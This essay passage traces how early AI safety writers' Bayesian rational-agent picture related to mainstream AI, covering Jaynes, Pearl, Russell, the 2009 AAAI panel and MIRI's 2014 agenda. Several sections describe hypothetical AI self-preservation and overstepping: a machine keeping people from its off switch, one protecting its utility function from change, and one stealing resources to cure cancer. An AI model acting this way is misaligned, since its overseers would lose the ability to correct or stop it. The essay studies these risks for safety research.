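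Jaynes's *Probability Theory* (2003) begins with a policeman who hears a burglar alarm at night and sees a masked man climb out of a jeweller's broken window with a bag of jewellery. The policeman decides at once that the man is a thief. His reasoning is good, but it isn't a proof, because the man might own the shop and be rescuing his stock on the way home from a masked ball, without his key, after a passing lorry threw a stone through the window. The reasoning also depends on experience. If policemen saw such scenes several times a night and the man always turned out to be innocent, they would soon ignore them.

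Jaynes thought that people go wrong by treating probabilities as physical properties of things, when they really describe someone's information. He called this the mind projection fallacy. In *Probability Theory as Logic* (1990) he illustrates the difference with events that occur at random at a steady rate, such as clicks from a radiation counter. Suppose we know that the counter averages 3 clicks a minute. For the first minute we should expect 3. Now we learn that it clicked 10 times in the first two minutes. The probability of n clicks in the first minute is then:

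P(n | 10 clicks in two minutes) = [10! ÷ (n! × (10 − n)!)] × (1/2)¹⁰

The average of this distribution is 5, and the rate of 3 a minute no longer appears in the formula. Later clicks can't have caused earlier ones, yet learning the total changes what we should believe about the first minute. Jaynes concluded that probabilities follow logical connections, which may run against the direction of cause and effect.

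Jaynes looked for the rules of such reasoning by asking how one would design a robot to do it. Like Cheeseman in 1985, he built on Richard Cox's conditions and concluded that only the rules of probability meet them. He called the first condition, that a real number represents each degree of plausibility, "practically forced on us", because the robot's brain has to work by some physical process, such as storing a voltage. This is a weak reason, since a machine can store two voltages as easily as one. His opponents would still have to refute his other claim, that no consistent theory could do without the condition.

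The robot was a device for thinking with. Toffoli compares it to the Turing machine and to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that physicists use to test their ideas about heat. Jaynes introduces it as "an imaginary being" and says that his subject is how one ought to reason, not how brains work. (The abstract of an older paper of his, *How Does the Brain Do Plausible Reasoning?*, does start from the human brain, and derives the same rules.)

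An AI system has to do much that this robot doesn't. The robot has no goals, and only two of the book's 22 chapters are about decisions. It can't see or hear. People give it statements that are definitely true or false, so it can consider whether Beethoven ever met Berlioz but not whether Beethoven wrote better music. It always uses all the relevant evidence, however long that takes. In a footnote, Jaynes says that much of AI consists of "ad hoc devices" for making a machine grasp what a statement means, and that his own theory hardly has this problem. This is because the person who writes down the hypotheses has already worked out what they mean.

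A reader could still take the robot as a design for a real machine. Jaynes says the robot is "quite literally real" in one respect, because computers now do nearly all serious probability calculations, and anyone who programs them to do so is designing part of a robot's brain. He complains that most of these programs use improvised methods, and says that any method that conflicts with probability theory must produce inconsistencies if applied widely enough.

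Yudkowsky took a theory of belief from Jaynes, but his reasons for distrusting machines must have come from elsewhere. Jaynes thought computers were safer than people for some tasks, because they don't get bored or confused by emotion and have no "hidden motives opposed to ours".

### From a tool to a law

Yudkowsky says that *Probability Theory* presented the subject as a set of rules "inviolable on pain of paradox". Jaynes would solve a problem in several ways, get the same answer each time, and then find the step where someone else's different answer went wrong. Yudkowsky concluded that anyone who approximates the rules, even out of necessity, will do less than optimally. This is true by definition for a reasoner with unlimited time. But Horvitz had pointed out in 1987 that for anyone else, an approximate answer in time is better than an exact one too late.

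The contrast with AGI impressed him most. He had spent years arguing with people who hoped to build one, and found that no two of them had the same plan for making it friendly. Often they invented a plan on the spot when he asked. When they said they couldn't see why it would fail, he took this as a sign of their ignorance, then realised that the same was true of his own plans. He decided he needed to understand his subject as well as Jaynes understood probability, so he threw out his earlier theories and began to study probability and decision theory, hoping to extend them to machines that modify themselves.

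Yudkowsky wanted a Bayesian foundation because a mistake might be fatal. His reason is little evidence of what other people would build, and in 2008 he thought most of them were still collecting tools. Mainstream researchers had mostly come to probability for other reasons. Heckerman and his colleagues wanted correct diagnoses, and speech researchers wanted fewer recognition errors.

Pearl's *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* is the only book in the essay from the centre of mainstream AI. Yudkowsky had earlier given some thought to nonmonotonic logics, which let a program withdraw a conclusion when it learns of an exception. When he read Pearl, he could imagine how much time he would have wasted inventing special cases if he hadn't known the probabilistic approach. He concluded more generally that precision, though inconvenient, can save whole careers.

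This is direct evidence that Yudkowsky learned from the AI of the day. But he came to Pearl after Jaynes and after he had, as he recalls it, already begun to see thinking in terms of Bayes-structure. If the order is right, Pearl strengthened a conviction he already had. His views also resemble those of Bayesian AI researchers because both drew on Jaynes. Cheeseman had taken the principle of maximum entropy from Jaynes in 1985, long before Yudkowsky read Jaynes's book. Admiring the book was not eccentric by then. Toffoli wrote in 2004 that it no longer took courage to call oneself a Bayesian, and that younger students of statistics didn't know there had ever been a dispute.

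### Good, Hanson and AutoClass

I. J. Good, the statistician who had distinguished two types of rationality, looks like an obvious source for the idea of a Bayesian AGI. He was a committed Bayesian who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes. In 1965 he described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of these activities, it could design a better machine, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". The Singularity Institute adopted both the argument and the phrase.

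Although Good was a lifelong Bayesian, he did not expect the machine to consist of Bayes' rule. He speculated that the first one would probably contain huge artificial neural circuits, and he based much of his paper on a theory of how groups of neurons in the brain work together. The early safety writers could learn from him why a capable machine might soon become far more capable, but they had to get its design from somewhere else.

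The economist Robin Hanson is a more direct personal link. Around 1990 he worked at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, where Cheeseman had moved. He worked with Cheeseman and John Stutz on AutoClass, a program that sorts objects into classes without being told what the classes are. One of its early uses was to sort stars by their infrared light, which a satellite had recorded.

AutoClass assumes that each class produces measurements with certain probabilities, and gives every object a probability of belonging to each class. Choosing the number of classes is harder. One class for every object would fit the data perfectly but group nothing. A Bayesian program avoids this by averaging over all the possible settings of a class instead of choosing the best one, so it favors an extra class only if the class improves the fit enough to outweigh the added complexity.

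Coins show how this works. Suppose that we toss two coins ten times each and want to know whether they have the same bias, with every bias equally probable beforehand. For a particular sequence of n tosses with h heads:

P(sequence) = h! × (n − h)! ÷ (n + 1)!

If the coins give 5 and 6 heads, the results are about 1.8 times more probable with one shared bias than with two separate ones, even though two biases would fit slightly better. If they give 1 and 9 heads, two biases make the results about 320 times more probable. The preference for simplicity comes from the calculation, without a penalty added by hand.

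Hanson later started the blog Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky published his essays on Bayes from 2006 onwards, including *Searching for Bayes-Structure*. One of the people closest to the early safety writers had therefore done Bayesian AI research with Cheeseman, its most combative defender. But the blog began five years after *Creating Friendly AI*. Hanson might have influenced Yudkowsky earlier, since both wrote to the Extropians mailing list in the 1990s, but Yudkowsky's account of his conversion mentions neither Hanson nor Cheeseman. The link shows only that the two groups overlapped.

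### Utility from economics

Omohundro's picture came from economics, particularly *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Their theorem shows how to get utilities from choices. Suppose a woman's best possible holiday is a trip to Rome, which we assign a utility of 1, and her worst is staying at home, which we assign 0. She can choose between a weekend at the seaside and a lottery ticket that sends her to Rome with probability p and otherwise leaves her at home. If she finds the two equally attractive when p is 0.7, the seaside weekend has a utility of 0.7.

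Any gamble on the three holidays now reduces to a gamble between Rome and home. An even chance of Rome or the seaside, for example, is as good to her as an 85% chance of Rome. The theorem says that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, provided that:

- she can compare any two gambles;
- her preferences never go round in a circle;
- no outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else;
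- her preference between two gambles stays the same when each is mixed in equal proportion with a third.

This theorem takes probabilities as given, like those of a roulette wheel. It supports the half of the picture that concerns goals, but doesn't explain where beliefs come from or how evidence should change them. For that, Omohundro relied on later work, including Savage's, which derives both probabilities and utilities from choices.

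Omohundro could have drawn on AI instead of economics for this, since Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook lists similar conditions in its chapter on simple decisions. He was also a machine learning researcher. In the early 1990s he and Andreas Stolcke presented, at the neural networks conference NIPS, a way of learning hidden Markov models. Their program starts with a model that stores every training example, then merges hidden states as long as each merger raises the model's posterior probability. Of the chief early safety writers, Omohundro is therefore the clearest example of someone from mainstream AI. He still chose to argue from economics, because economists had a theory of what an agent wants.

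### What they told others to read

*Recommended Reading for Friendly AI Research*, a post from autumn 2010 on LessWrong, the discussion site that grew out of Yudkowsky's blogging, recommends Yudkowsky's essays and his 2008 chapter on AI risk, a book by Gary Drescher, several posts on decision theory, and ten textbooks of pure mathematics, mostly on logic, set theory, algebra, topology and category theory. It includes no textbooks on AI or probability. If the Bayesian picture had come straight from AI textbooks, one might expect its supporters to recommend them.

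A reader complained that none of the references mentioned any existing AI research, and warned that the site risked becoming a mathematical social club or a "probability based religion". The compiler answered that the main mystery was how to define an AI's goal, and that there was no point learning to solve a problem efficiently before knowing which problem to solve. By November 2011 the compiler no longer endorsed the mathematical part of the list.

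The list was one member's, not the Singularity Institute's, and it came too late to show where anyone first got the Bayesian picture. It shows that some people in the community thought they could work on safe AI without studying the AI that existed. Its books also include nothing by Jaynes or Pearl, whom Yudkowsky had named as turning points two years earlier, so a textbook's absence doesn't prove that it had no influence.

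Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher who was for a time the institute's director of research, did recommend Russell and Norvig. His *AGI Curriculum* lists their textbook among books with ideas worth knowing for anyone who is going to work on AGI, but warns that it is "a narrow AI book". By 2010, Yudkowsky had also influenced the textbook. The LessWrong post *Singularity and Friendly AI in the Dominant AI Textbook* quotes Russell and Norvig's discussion of his 2008 chapter and of his view that designers should build in friendliness.

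### Drexler's account of the origin

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thought the picture came from theories of human decision-making and had never described AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) says that studies of superintelligence usually put the AI in the role of a mind inside a rational agent with a utility function, and that theorists first developed this agent as an idealised model of human decision makers. They removed human values, goals and limits, but left a place for a mind that decides what to do, which Drexler calls a "mind-shaped slot". He thought that writers who warned against imagining machines as people were still doing so in a more abstract way.

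He argues that other assumptions came with the slot. People tend to suppose that an advanced AI will exist continuously as an individual, learn from its own experience, improve by changing itself, and pursue goals in the wider world. These are traits of animals that software need not share. A self-driving car, for example, doesn't have to learn by itself. Its maker can collect experience from a thousand cars, which gather a given amount a thousand times faster than one car would, then train one program centrally, test it, and send copies to all of them.

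Drexler also thought people read too much into the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. A program that never does anything satisfies its conditions, as does one that values all outcomes equally, or one that acts only once and so has no chance to be inconsistent. A translation program might draw on vast knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology and still only translate text. It can't violate the theorem's conditions, but that is no reason to expect it to seek power. Even if every part of a large system is a rational agent, the whole need not maximise anything, because the parts may compete or criticise each other's work.

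He accepts that dangerous agents are possible. He grants that others have argued persuasively that AI systems may tend towards rational, mind-like superintelligence, by design or by accident, and he expects that people may build machines to pursue open-ended goals such as making money. But he argues that such agents occupy a small part of the range of possible intelligent systems, and that theorists had mistaken this part for the whole.

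Drexler is right that the idealised decision maker began as a model of people. Bernoulli's pauper, Ramsey's bettor and von Neumann and Morgenstern's players were all human. But the model spread beyond economics. By 1995 Russell and Norvig had applied it to taxis and vacuum cleaners, and soon afterwards Kaelbling and her colleagues used it to plan the movements of robots. In 2001 the standard AI textbook presented it as a general account of what an intelligent machine should do. The early safety writers could therefore have got the model from AI, so Drexler's account of its origin doesn't count against the view that they were extrapolating from the field.

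The early safety writers extrapolated from the field's theory instead of its products, and that choice is open to question. A forecaster who looked at working programs in 2005 would have seen a speech recogniser, a diagnostic network and a chess program, each doing one job for its user, and might have predicted a larger collection of such programs, which is close to what Drexler describes. Relying on theory was defensible at the time, because nobody knew how to get general intelligence out of a collection of narrow programs, and the rational agent was the only well-developed account of a complete intelligence. Drexler wrote between 2016 and 2018, when he could point to systems that helped design other AI systems.

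The model was first made for people, but that also matters little to the argument, because Omohundro had argued that a machine able to rewrite itself would come to fit the model better than people do. Drexler's more important reply is that progress doesn't require such a machine. Some programs can develop and test new programs while others translate texts or drive cars, so AI can improve faster and faster without any one system rewriting itself.

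## Where did their picture depart from mainstream AI?

The early safety writers largely agreed with AI textbooks about what an ideal agent would do with its beliefs and utilities. But they also made predictions about such agents that few AI researchers had made, and they said much less about difficulties those researchers had worked on for twenty years.

Some critics think they had departed entirely from mainstream AI, a charge that is fairer to some parts of their picture than to others. According to the wiki page *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, which is hostile to him, his idea of AGI differs starkly from that of mainstream researchers, and Bayesian methods do not scale. This is a poor description of AI before 2010, when the standard textbook defined rationality by expected performance and speech recognisers used hidden Markov models.

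### One method for every domain

The textbook definition of a rational agent covered every domain, but researchers' methods did not. Pathfinder depended on one pathologist's knowledge of lymph nodes, so a team that wanted to diagnose heart disease would have had to draw a new network. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2012) repeats Yudkowsky's claim that programmers could leave a Bayesian program to discover planetary orbits. In a comment printed with that chapter, the philosopher Colin Allen called the claim "facile".

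Allen took the subject seriously. He had written a book on artificial moral agents with Wendell Wallach, and they followed AI researchers' discussions of the long term on their blog, in posts such as *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Wallach and Allen, 2009). He objected that engineers always start with an existing design as well as a target, and repeatedly change and test that design, so the risks depend on which design they start with. A machine that reasons from explicit principles will fail in different ways from one whose behaviour emerges from low-level learning, and an AI descended from self-driving cars may be dangerous in different ways from one descended from military robots. Allen also asked whether Bayesian theory, if it could be used to discover orbits, could be used to discover how to make an AI "nice", and if not, why not.

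Any system that people could build in 2008 needed someone to supply the hypotheses, and often the observations too. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, makes this point in *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a talk from about 2014. Researchers had developed reasoning, planning and decision-theoretic methods assuming that something else would identify what was in front of the system. His example is Stanley, Sebastian Thrun's 2005 robot car, which Selman says drove around "blind".

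Allen is therefore right about the example, but the complaint does less to weaken the rest of the chapter, which warns that people overestimate how well they understand AI. Yudkowsky had also argued in 2002 that no single principle would produce intelligence, so he did not consistently hold the view Allen attacked.

### A fixed goal

In a Markov decision process, the designer sets the rewards and the agent treats them as fixed. Omohundro adopted this assumption and argued that a capable machine would protect its utility function from change.

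The machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2016, thought that expecting a superintelligence to have a single final goal was a misunderstanding of the field. The objective functions that engineers write work well only for simple tasks, such as sorting items into classes. He argued that even the simplest person balances many goals that sometimes conflict, so a machine with one simplistic goal would be worse than people at something important and would not count as superintelligent.

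However, a single utility function can weigh many goals against each other, as the heart patient's did. A narrow goal also does not necessarily make a machine less capable, since having no goal beyond chess does not make a chess program play worse. Lawrence's argument works if having sensible values is part of being intelligent, which he believed, but the early safety writers used "intelligence" to mean skill at reaching any kind of goal.

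Stuart Russell had a different objection to fixed goals. Since 1995, his textbook had included a warning that a cleaning robot might dump dirt in order to clean it up again. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he argued that it was a mistake to give machines fixed objectives at all, a practice he called the standard model of AI. He reasoned that people cannot state everything they care about, and that a capable machine will pursue what they did state at the expense of the rest. He proposed machines that try to satisfy people's preferences but start out unsure what those are, and learn about them from what people do.

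Suppose a robot has a plan that its owner would value at 10 with a probability of 60%, and at −10 with a probability of 40%. If it goes ahead at once, the expected utility is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it lets her decide first, she will stop the plan when it is bad, and the expected utility is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore has a reason to let her switch it off. A robot that was certain of its goal would gain nothing by waiting. The value of a medical test is calculated the same way, so Russell was repairing the theory of expected utility using its own methods.

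Yudkowsky had long had a similar idea. The AI he designed in 2001 treated its programmers' statements as evidence about what its goals should be. In a comment on Jacob Steinhardt's *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, an essay from about 2014, he suggested an AI that learns its utility function and asks its programmers whenever it is unsure, perhaps after calculating what the answer would be worth. In this respect, Russell's later proposal is more like Yudkowsky's design than like the agent in the first edition of Russell's own textbook.

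### Self-improvement

Mainstream researchers wrote programs that learned, but their textbooks did not teach students to expect a program that would repeatedly redesign itself until it far surpassed people. The early safety writers took that expectation from I. J. Good, and even some of their friends rejected part of it. Robin Hanson, who had worked on Bayesian AI at NASA, accepted that machines would eventually do nearly all mental tasks better than people. But in a 2014 passage quoted on the *Eliezer Yudkowsky* page, he found it implausible that one project's machine would go within weeks from losing to a single person to taking over the world, which he called a "local explosion".

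A Bayesian model can even serve as an argument against an intelligence explosion. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, starts from a formula of Bostrom's:

rate of growth in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the machine, and recalcitrance is how hard the machine is to improve. If the effort equals the machine's own intelligence and recalcitrance stays at 1, intelligence grows exponentially, by a factor of about 2.7 per unit of time. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to intelligence, because the machine makes the easy improvements first, intelligence grows by only a constant amount per unit of time.

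To find out which is more likely, Benthall considers a machine that predicts by Bayes' rule. It can improve in four ways:

- It can calculate more accurately, but never better than exactly.
- It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It can have a better prior, but it has no intelligent way to choose one, because the prior is whatever it believes before it has seen any data.
- It can get better data, but for that it has to deal with the outside world, which may be slow or expensive.

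He concluded that a machine cannot improve its predictions very far just by rewriting its own program, so he thought the people who regulate hardware and data might matter more than those who design algorithms.

A limit on accuracy constrains only a machine that is already close to it. Exact inference is NP-hard, so real programs may be far below the limit and have a lot to gain from better algorithms. The argument about priors also applies only to an ideal reasoner. An actual program that has considered only circular orbits could start considering elliptical ones without new data. A machine that can earn money can also buy hardware and data. Benthall says his argument is not decisive. But he and Bostrom could start from the same kind of agent and disagree about the danger, so the expectation of an intelligence explosion must also depend on assumptions about how hard improvement is.

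### Proof that goals survive

Yudkowsky also wanted the machine to prove that its goal would survive each change to its program. Engineers already used mathematical proof to check chips and critical software, but those designs stayed the same afterwards. A closer precedent was the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003 and Yudkowsky cited. It would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement by its existing standard. Schmidhuber was an academic AI researcher, so the idea did not begin with the safety writers, but it was far from what most of the field did.

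Engineers can write a program in a style that makes its behaviour provable, as chip designers do. The logician Henry Rice showed in 1953 that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a given way, but this does not rule out proofs about particular programs. It is harder to say in mathematical terms what the machine should do in a world that nobody has fully described. Selman, who wanted AI systems to have provable limits on their behaviour, named unpredictable environments as one of the obstacles.

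### The AAAI panel

By 2008 Eric Horvitz, who had spent his career on decision-theoretic systems, was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which had supposedly once voted probability irrelevant. He convened a panel on the long-term future of AI, with Selman as his co-chair. Participants in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* included Greg Cooper, who had proved that inference is NP-hard; Thrun, who had co-written *Probabilistic Robotics*; and Craig Boutilier and Michael Wellman, who worked on decision-theoretic planning. If the Bayesian theory of agents naturally led people to fear AGI, many of these researchers should have feared it.

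Their picture did not depart from mainstream AI. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, report "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about a large-scale loss of control. One of the panel's three groups studied these fears and suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were and focusing on more immediate problems. Another group discussed how criminals or hostile governments might use AI, for example in malware that learned about its victims over a long period before acting. The third considered legal and ethical questions, such as who should pay when an autonomous system does costly and unexpected harm.

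The interim report does not explain why the panel thought an explosion unlikely. It mentions that AI scientists found the field's progress somewhat disappointing, which is a reason to expect AGI to arrive late but not to expect it to be safe. It names Ray Kurzweil, novels and films as sources of popular expectations, but does not mention Omohundro, whose paper on the drives of self-improving systems had appeared the year before, or answer his argument. The panel's scepticism is therefore only weak evidence that leading researchers were right, though it is good evidence of what they believed.

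The panel still agreed that more research would be valuable on how to understand and verify what complex systems might do, and some members wanted a more precise definition of "intelligence explosion". When a 2012 collection reprinted the report, the AI researcher Itamar Arel replied that dismissing such possibilities might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions".

About five years after the panel met, Selman recalled that its members had seen no great urgency and had felt that the warnings were too alarmist and came from outside AI, though Omohundro, at least, had published machine learning research. He thought a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machines were finally starting to see and hear. They still did not agree on what to do. Horvitz helped start a study of AI's effects that was meant to last a hundred years, and traced it back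 to the panel in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014). According to Benthall, Russell called on AI researchers that same year to take the danger from superintelligence seriously, because even a small chance of it was grave.

Russell and Horvitz had both built their careers on the rational agent model. That model did not change between 2009 and 2014, so it cannot explain the change in opinion. Selman attributes the change to improvements in the machines.

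### Limits on prediction

The early safety writers knew that exact Bayesian reasoning was impossible in practice, but they rarely asked how good an approximation could be with limited computation. Cooper, Horvitz and Russell had already studied that question.

Lawrence thought this had led Bostrom to overestimate what a superintelligence could foresee. Errors in a forecast grow with time, and a detailed simulation of the world becomes exponentially harder the further ahead it runs. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, a machine that starts with an error a thousand times smaller can forecast only about 20 days further ahead. Extra intelligence would therefore bring smaller and smaller returns, although 20 more days of foresight might be enough to win a contest. Lawrence still agreed with Bostrom that the limit was probably far above human ability.

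Lawrence also criticised Bostrom's example of a machine whose goal is to make a million paperclips. The machine can never be certain that it has counted correctly, so it keeps using resources to make more. Lawrence replied that an intelligent agent responds to uncertainty by waiting and saving its energy. For an agent that maximises expected utility, the right response depends on its goal. Suppose success is worth 1, and the machine assigns a one-in-a-billion probability to being a few paperclips short. Making another batch is then worthwhile only if the resources it uses are worth less than a billionth. A machine that places a reasonable value on resources will stop, as Lawrence expected, but one whose designers mentioned only paperclips will keep making them.

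### Learning without a prior

Mainstream AI also had learning methods that did not start from a prior, such as those from statistical learning theory. Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, defended several of them to an audience that mostly admired Bayes. For simplicity, he used "frequentist" to mean everything that was not Bayesian.

One of his examples is sparse recovery, the problem of working out a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, from measurements that are each a known weighted sum of the numbers. A Bayesian can easily write down a suitable prior, but if ten numbers out of a thousand are not zero, there are about 10²³ possible sets of ten to consider. A standard non-Bayesian method picks, from all the lists that fit the measurements, the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. A computer can do this quickly, and if the weights are random and there are enough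 measurements, the result is almost always exactly right.

His favourite example is about betting on horses. Before each race, a bettor can see what N other people are betting. She gives them all equal weight at first, and divides her money according to the weights. After each race she reduces everyone's weight, by more for those who lost more. If a race can cost anyone between 0 and 1, then with the right rate of reduction, her results after T races satisfy:

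her average loss ≤ average loss of the best bettor + √(ln N ÷ 2T)

With a billion other bettors and 10,000 races, the last term is about 0.03. The formula looks like the one from statistical learning theory, but that one requires old and new examples to come independently from the same source. Here the races can be connected in any way, and an enemy could even fix the results. The bettor does not have to believe that anyone she follows is right.

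Bayes' rule is a special case. If the loss is the logarithmic score from Yudkowsky's 2005 essay, the method that achieves such a guarantee is Bayesian updating, with the weights as the probabilities. For other kinds of loss, the method is a different rule. Steinhardt also replaces the bettors with all possible computer programs. The resulting method, a rival to Solomonoff's, predicts nearly as well as any program, given enough data, even if no program produced the data.

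Yudkowsky doubted that such guarantees would help with a dangerous AI. The AI in his smiley-face example might make people happy until it was clever enough to do something else, so its good record would not reveal the problem. The betting formula also assumes that the loss on a single race is never more than 1, so it does not cover an irrecoverable mistake. Steinhardt replied that any machine close to human intelligence would cope with such a change of context. He added that a Bayesian is no safer, because she merely assigns a low prior to worlds in which moving a speck of dust destroys everything. When pressed for a design, he too proposed a machine that could consult its programmers, with a small penalty each time.

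### Pearl becomes half a Bayesian

Judea Pearl did much to make probability practical in AI, but by 2001 he no longer thought it was enough. In *Bayesianism and Causality, or, Why I Am Only a Half-Bayesian* (Pearl, 2001), he gives the three reasons he had become a Bayesian thirty years earlier: it is silly to ignore what we already know, it is natural to express that knowledge as probabilities, and the effect of mistakes in the prior will disappear as data accumulate. He still accepted the first reason, but he had come to doubt the second and thought the third was false in general.

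His difficulty with the second was that most of what people know is about causes. Everyone knows that symptoms do not cause diseases, but the language of probability can express only that the two tend to occur together.

The burglar alarm shows the difference. If the homeowner hears her alarm, the probability of a burglary rises from 0.1% to about 37%. If she sets the alarm off herself by pressing its test button, the probability should stay at 0.1%. Pearl writes the second case with a new symbol, "do":

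P(burglary | alarm) = 0.37
P(burglary | do(alarm)) = 0.001

To calculate the second, one deletes Alarm's table from the network, fixes Alarm at "ringing", and leaves the other tables unchanged. This works only if the arrows run from causes to effects. A network with its arrows in another order can represent the same joint distribution but give the wrong answer about the button, so the joint distribution alone is not enough to predict what will happen when someone acts.

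Causal beliefs also explain why more data may not eliminate the influence of priors. Suppose one doctor thinks smoking causes lung cancer, and another thinks some gene causes both smoking and cancer. If both theories predict the same statistics, a million more medical records will not bring the doctors closer to agreement. They need an experiment or other knowledge about causes.

Pearl's point matters for any rational agent, because choosing an action requires knowing what the action would do. Decision theorists had usually supplied this knowledge by hand, for example in the transition function of a Markov decision process. A Bayesian can reply that she can assign probabilities to different causal networks and update them. Pearl would not have objected, since he wanted to add causes to Bayesian reasoning, but she would then be using more than probability theory. By the time Yudkowsky published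 *Creating Friendly AI*, Pearl had given up the view that probability could express all knowledge.

### Bayes as a discipline for thought

Mainstream researchers used Bayes' rule to assist people or to measure people's mistakes. Yudkowsky and many of his readers tried to use it as a guide to forming beliefs on any subject. Steinhardt was once firmly convinced that Bayesian methods were superior, but he came to think that most statisticians would defend frequentist methods and that many who oversold Bayes were not statisticians.

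Steinhardt was unimpressed by the Dutch book argument. He compares it to interrupting a trader whose program is about to earn thousands of dollars, and telling her to check first that no combination of its trades could lose money. He would rather be right about the world than perfectly consistent. Bayesians also cite the complete class theorem, under which, roughly, any non-Bayesian method has a Bayesian counterpart that does at least as well in every possible world. Steinhardt answers that the theorem does not identify that counterpart, and that many Bayesian methods are terrible, since even a person with an absurd prior is a Bayesian.

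Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had always meant Bayes as a background theory of knowledge rather than a set of tools, and that people were free to use any algorithm that worked. He said that to change his mind, someone would have to show that Bayesian rules gave a wrong answer even with unlimited computing power and good prior knowledge. This answers the complaint that Bayesian methods are too slow, but it also means that the theory gives little guidance about which algorithms an AGI will use.

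But Yudkowsky also held that whenever a frequentist algorithm works, there should be a Bayesian explanation of why. One commenter mentioned an algorithm that learns the arrows of a causal graph. He said that in some cases nobody he knew of could write down the probability of the data under each hypothesis, so he could not even begin a Bayesian account. The later forum post *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* adds that statisticians have generally made discoveries by looking for techniques that work rather than for Bayesian explanations. Such an explanation may exist even if nobody has found it, but researchers in mainstream AI did not have to believe that it does.

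David Chapman, who had built an AI program called Pengi with Phil Agre, argued against the idea that probability is a complete theory of rationality. In *Probability theory does not extend logic*, on his site Meaningness, he traces the mistake to Jaynes's claim that probability extends logic. Probability theory extends only propositional logic, which joins whole statements with "and", "or" and "not" but cannot represent their internal structure. Modern logic can also express that *every* animal of some kind has a property, or that there *exists* an animal that stands in some relation to another.

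Suppose we believe that every vertebrate has exactly one father, and a DNA test then suggests that Arthur and Harold are both the father of Edward. The test clearly counts against the general belief, but probability theory alone can't show this, because it treats "every vertebrate has one father" and "Arthur is Edward's father" as two propositions with no logical connection. Someone has to use logic to connect them before applying Bayes' rule. Chapman reports that researchers have combined probability with logic only in restricted ways and still lack a general theory.

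The reply *Probability Does Extend Logic* treats Chapman's objections as mostly complaints about notation and ambiguous English, and asks for a specific problem that probability gets wrong. Chapman's argument does not include one, because he claims that probability needs help from logic, not that it gives false answers. He also grants that Cox was probably right in practice, since no rival to probability seems to work better. His argument therefore refutes Jaynes's slogan, but not the use of Bayes' rule to test how well someone has used evidence.

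AI researchers already knew about this gap, and some were trying to close it by extending Bayesian networks to objects and relations.

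## What happened to the picture when neural networks won?

If an AGI was going to have beliefs, a utility function and a rule for choosing actions, researchers could study each of these before anyone built one, as MIRI did in its 2014 agenda.

The utility function looked hardest to get right. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a machine that sets out to cure cancer and does it by stealing resources and kidnapping test subjects. Its makers meant "cure cancer without doing anything bad", but nobody can write down everything that phrase covers. Even a machine that worked out what they meant might not act on it, just as people use contraceptives although they know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction.

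MIRI therefore wanted a machine that learns values from examples. But examples that label happy people "good" and suffering people "bad" fit both the rule "make people happy" and the rule "make things that look like happy people", and a machine that learned the second might fill the world with smiling puppets. It would have to detect that the examples fit both rules and ask which one was meant. In another method, inverse reinforcement learning, the machine observes a person's behaviour and looks for the rewards that would make it sensible.

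A machine with a mistaken utility function also has a reason to stop anyone from correcting it. If it expects 10 units of utility from continuing to run and 0 if someone presses its off switch, it will keep people away from the switch. If its designers raise the utility of being switched off to 12, it will press the switch itself. They can make the two outcomes equal, but then it has no reason to repair the switch if it breaks. Stuart Armstrong proposed this last approach, which Soares and Fallenstein called a partial solution.

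Another problem arose for a machine that designs a smarter successor. It can't check every move in advance, because a successor whose moves it could fully predict would be no smarter. It has to rely on the successor's reasoning in general. Suppose both machines act only on what they can prove in the same system of logic. To rely on the successor's proofs, the first machine would have to prove that the system is sound, so that whatever the successor proves is true. But a theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that a system strong enough for arithmetic can prove this about all its own proofs only if it is inconsistent, in which case it proves everything. MIRI's researchers found ways around parts of this obstacle, but they also found that it carried over to early attempts to combine logic with probability.

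### A causal graph with a decision in it

MIRI's work on decision theory used Pearl's causal graphs directly. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) starts from Newcomb's problem, in which a superintelligent Predictor offers a player two boxes. Box A contains $1,000. Box B contains $1 million if the Predictor expected the player to take only B, and nothing if it expected her to take both. The Predictor has already filled the boxes and left, and its past predictions were right 999 times out of 1,000.

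Evidential decision theory treats an action as evidence about the world. On this view, taking only B is worth 0.999 × $1,000,000 = $999,000, and taking both is worth 0.001 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $2,000. Causal decision theory counts only what the action causes. The money is already in the box or it isn't, so taking both always yields $1,000 more than taking only B.

Many people side with the evidential theory here, but it gives bad advice elsewhere. Suppose a gene causes both fatal throat abscesses and a liking for chewing gum. Gum itself gives some protection, as in these death rates:

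| | Chews gum | Doesn't chew |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% | 99% |
| Lacks the gene | 8% | 11% |

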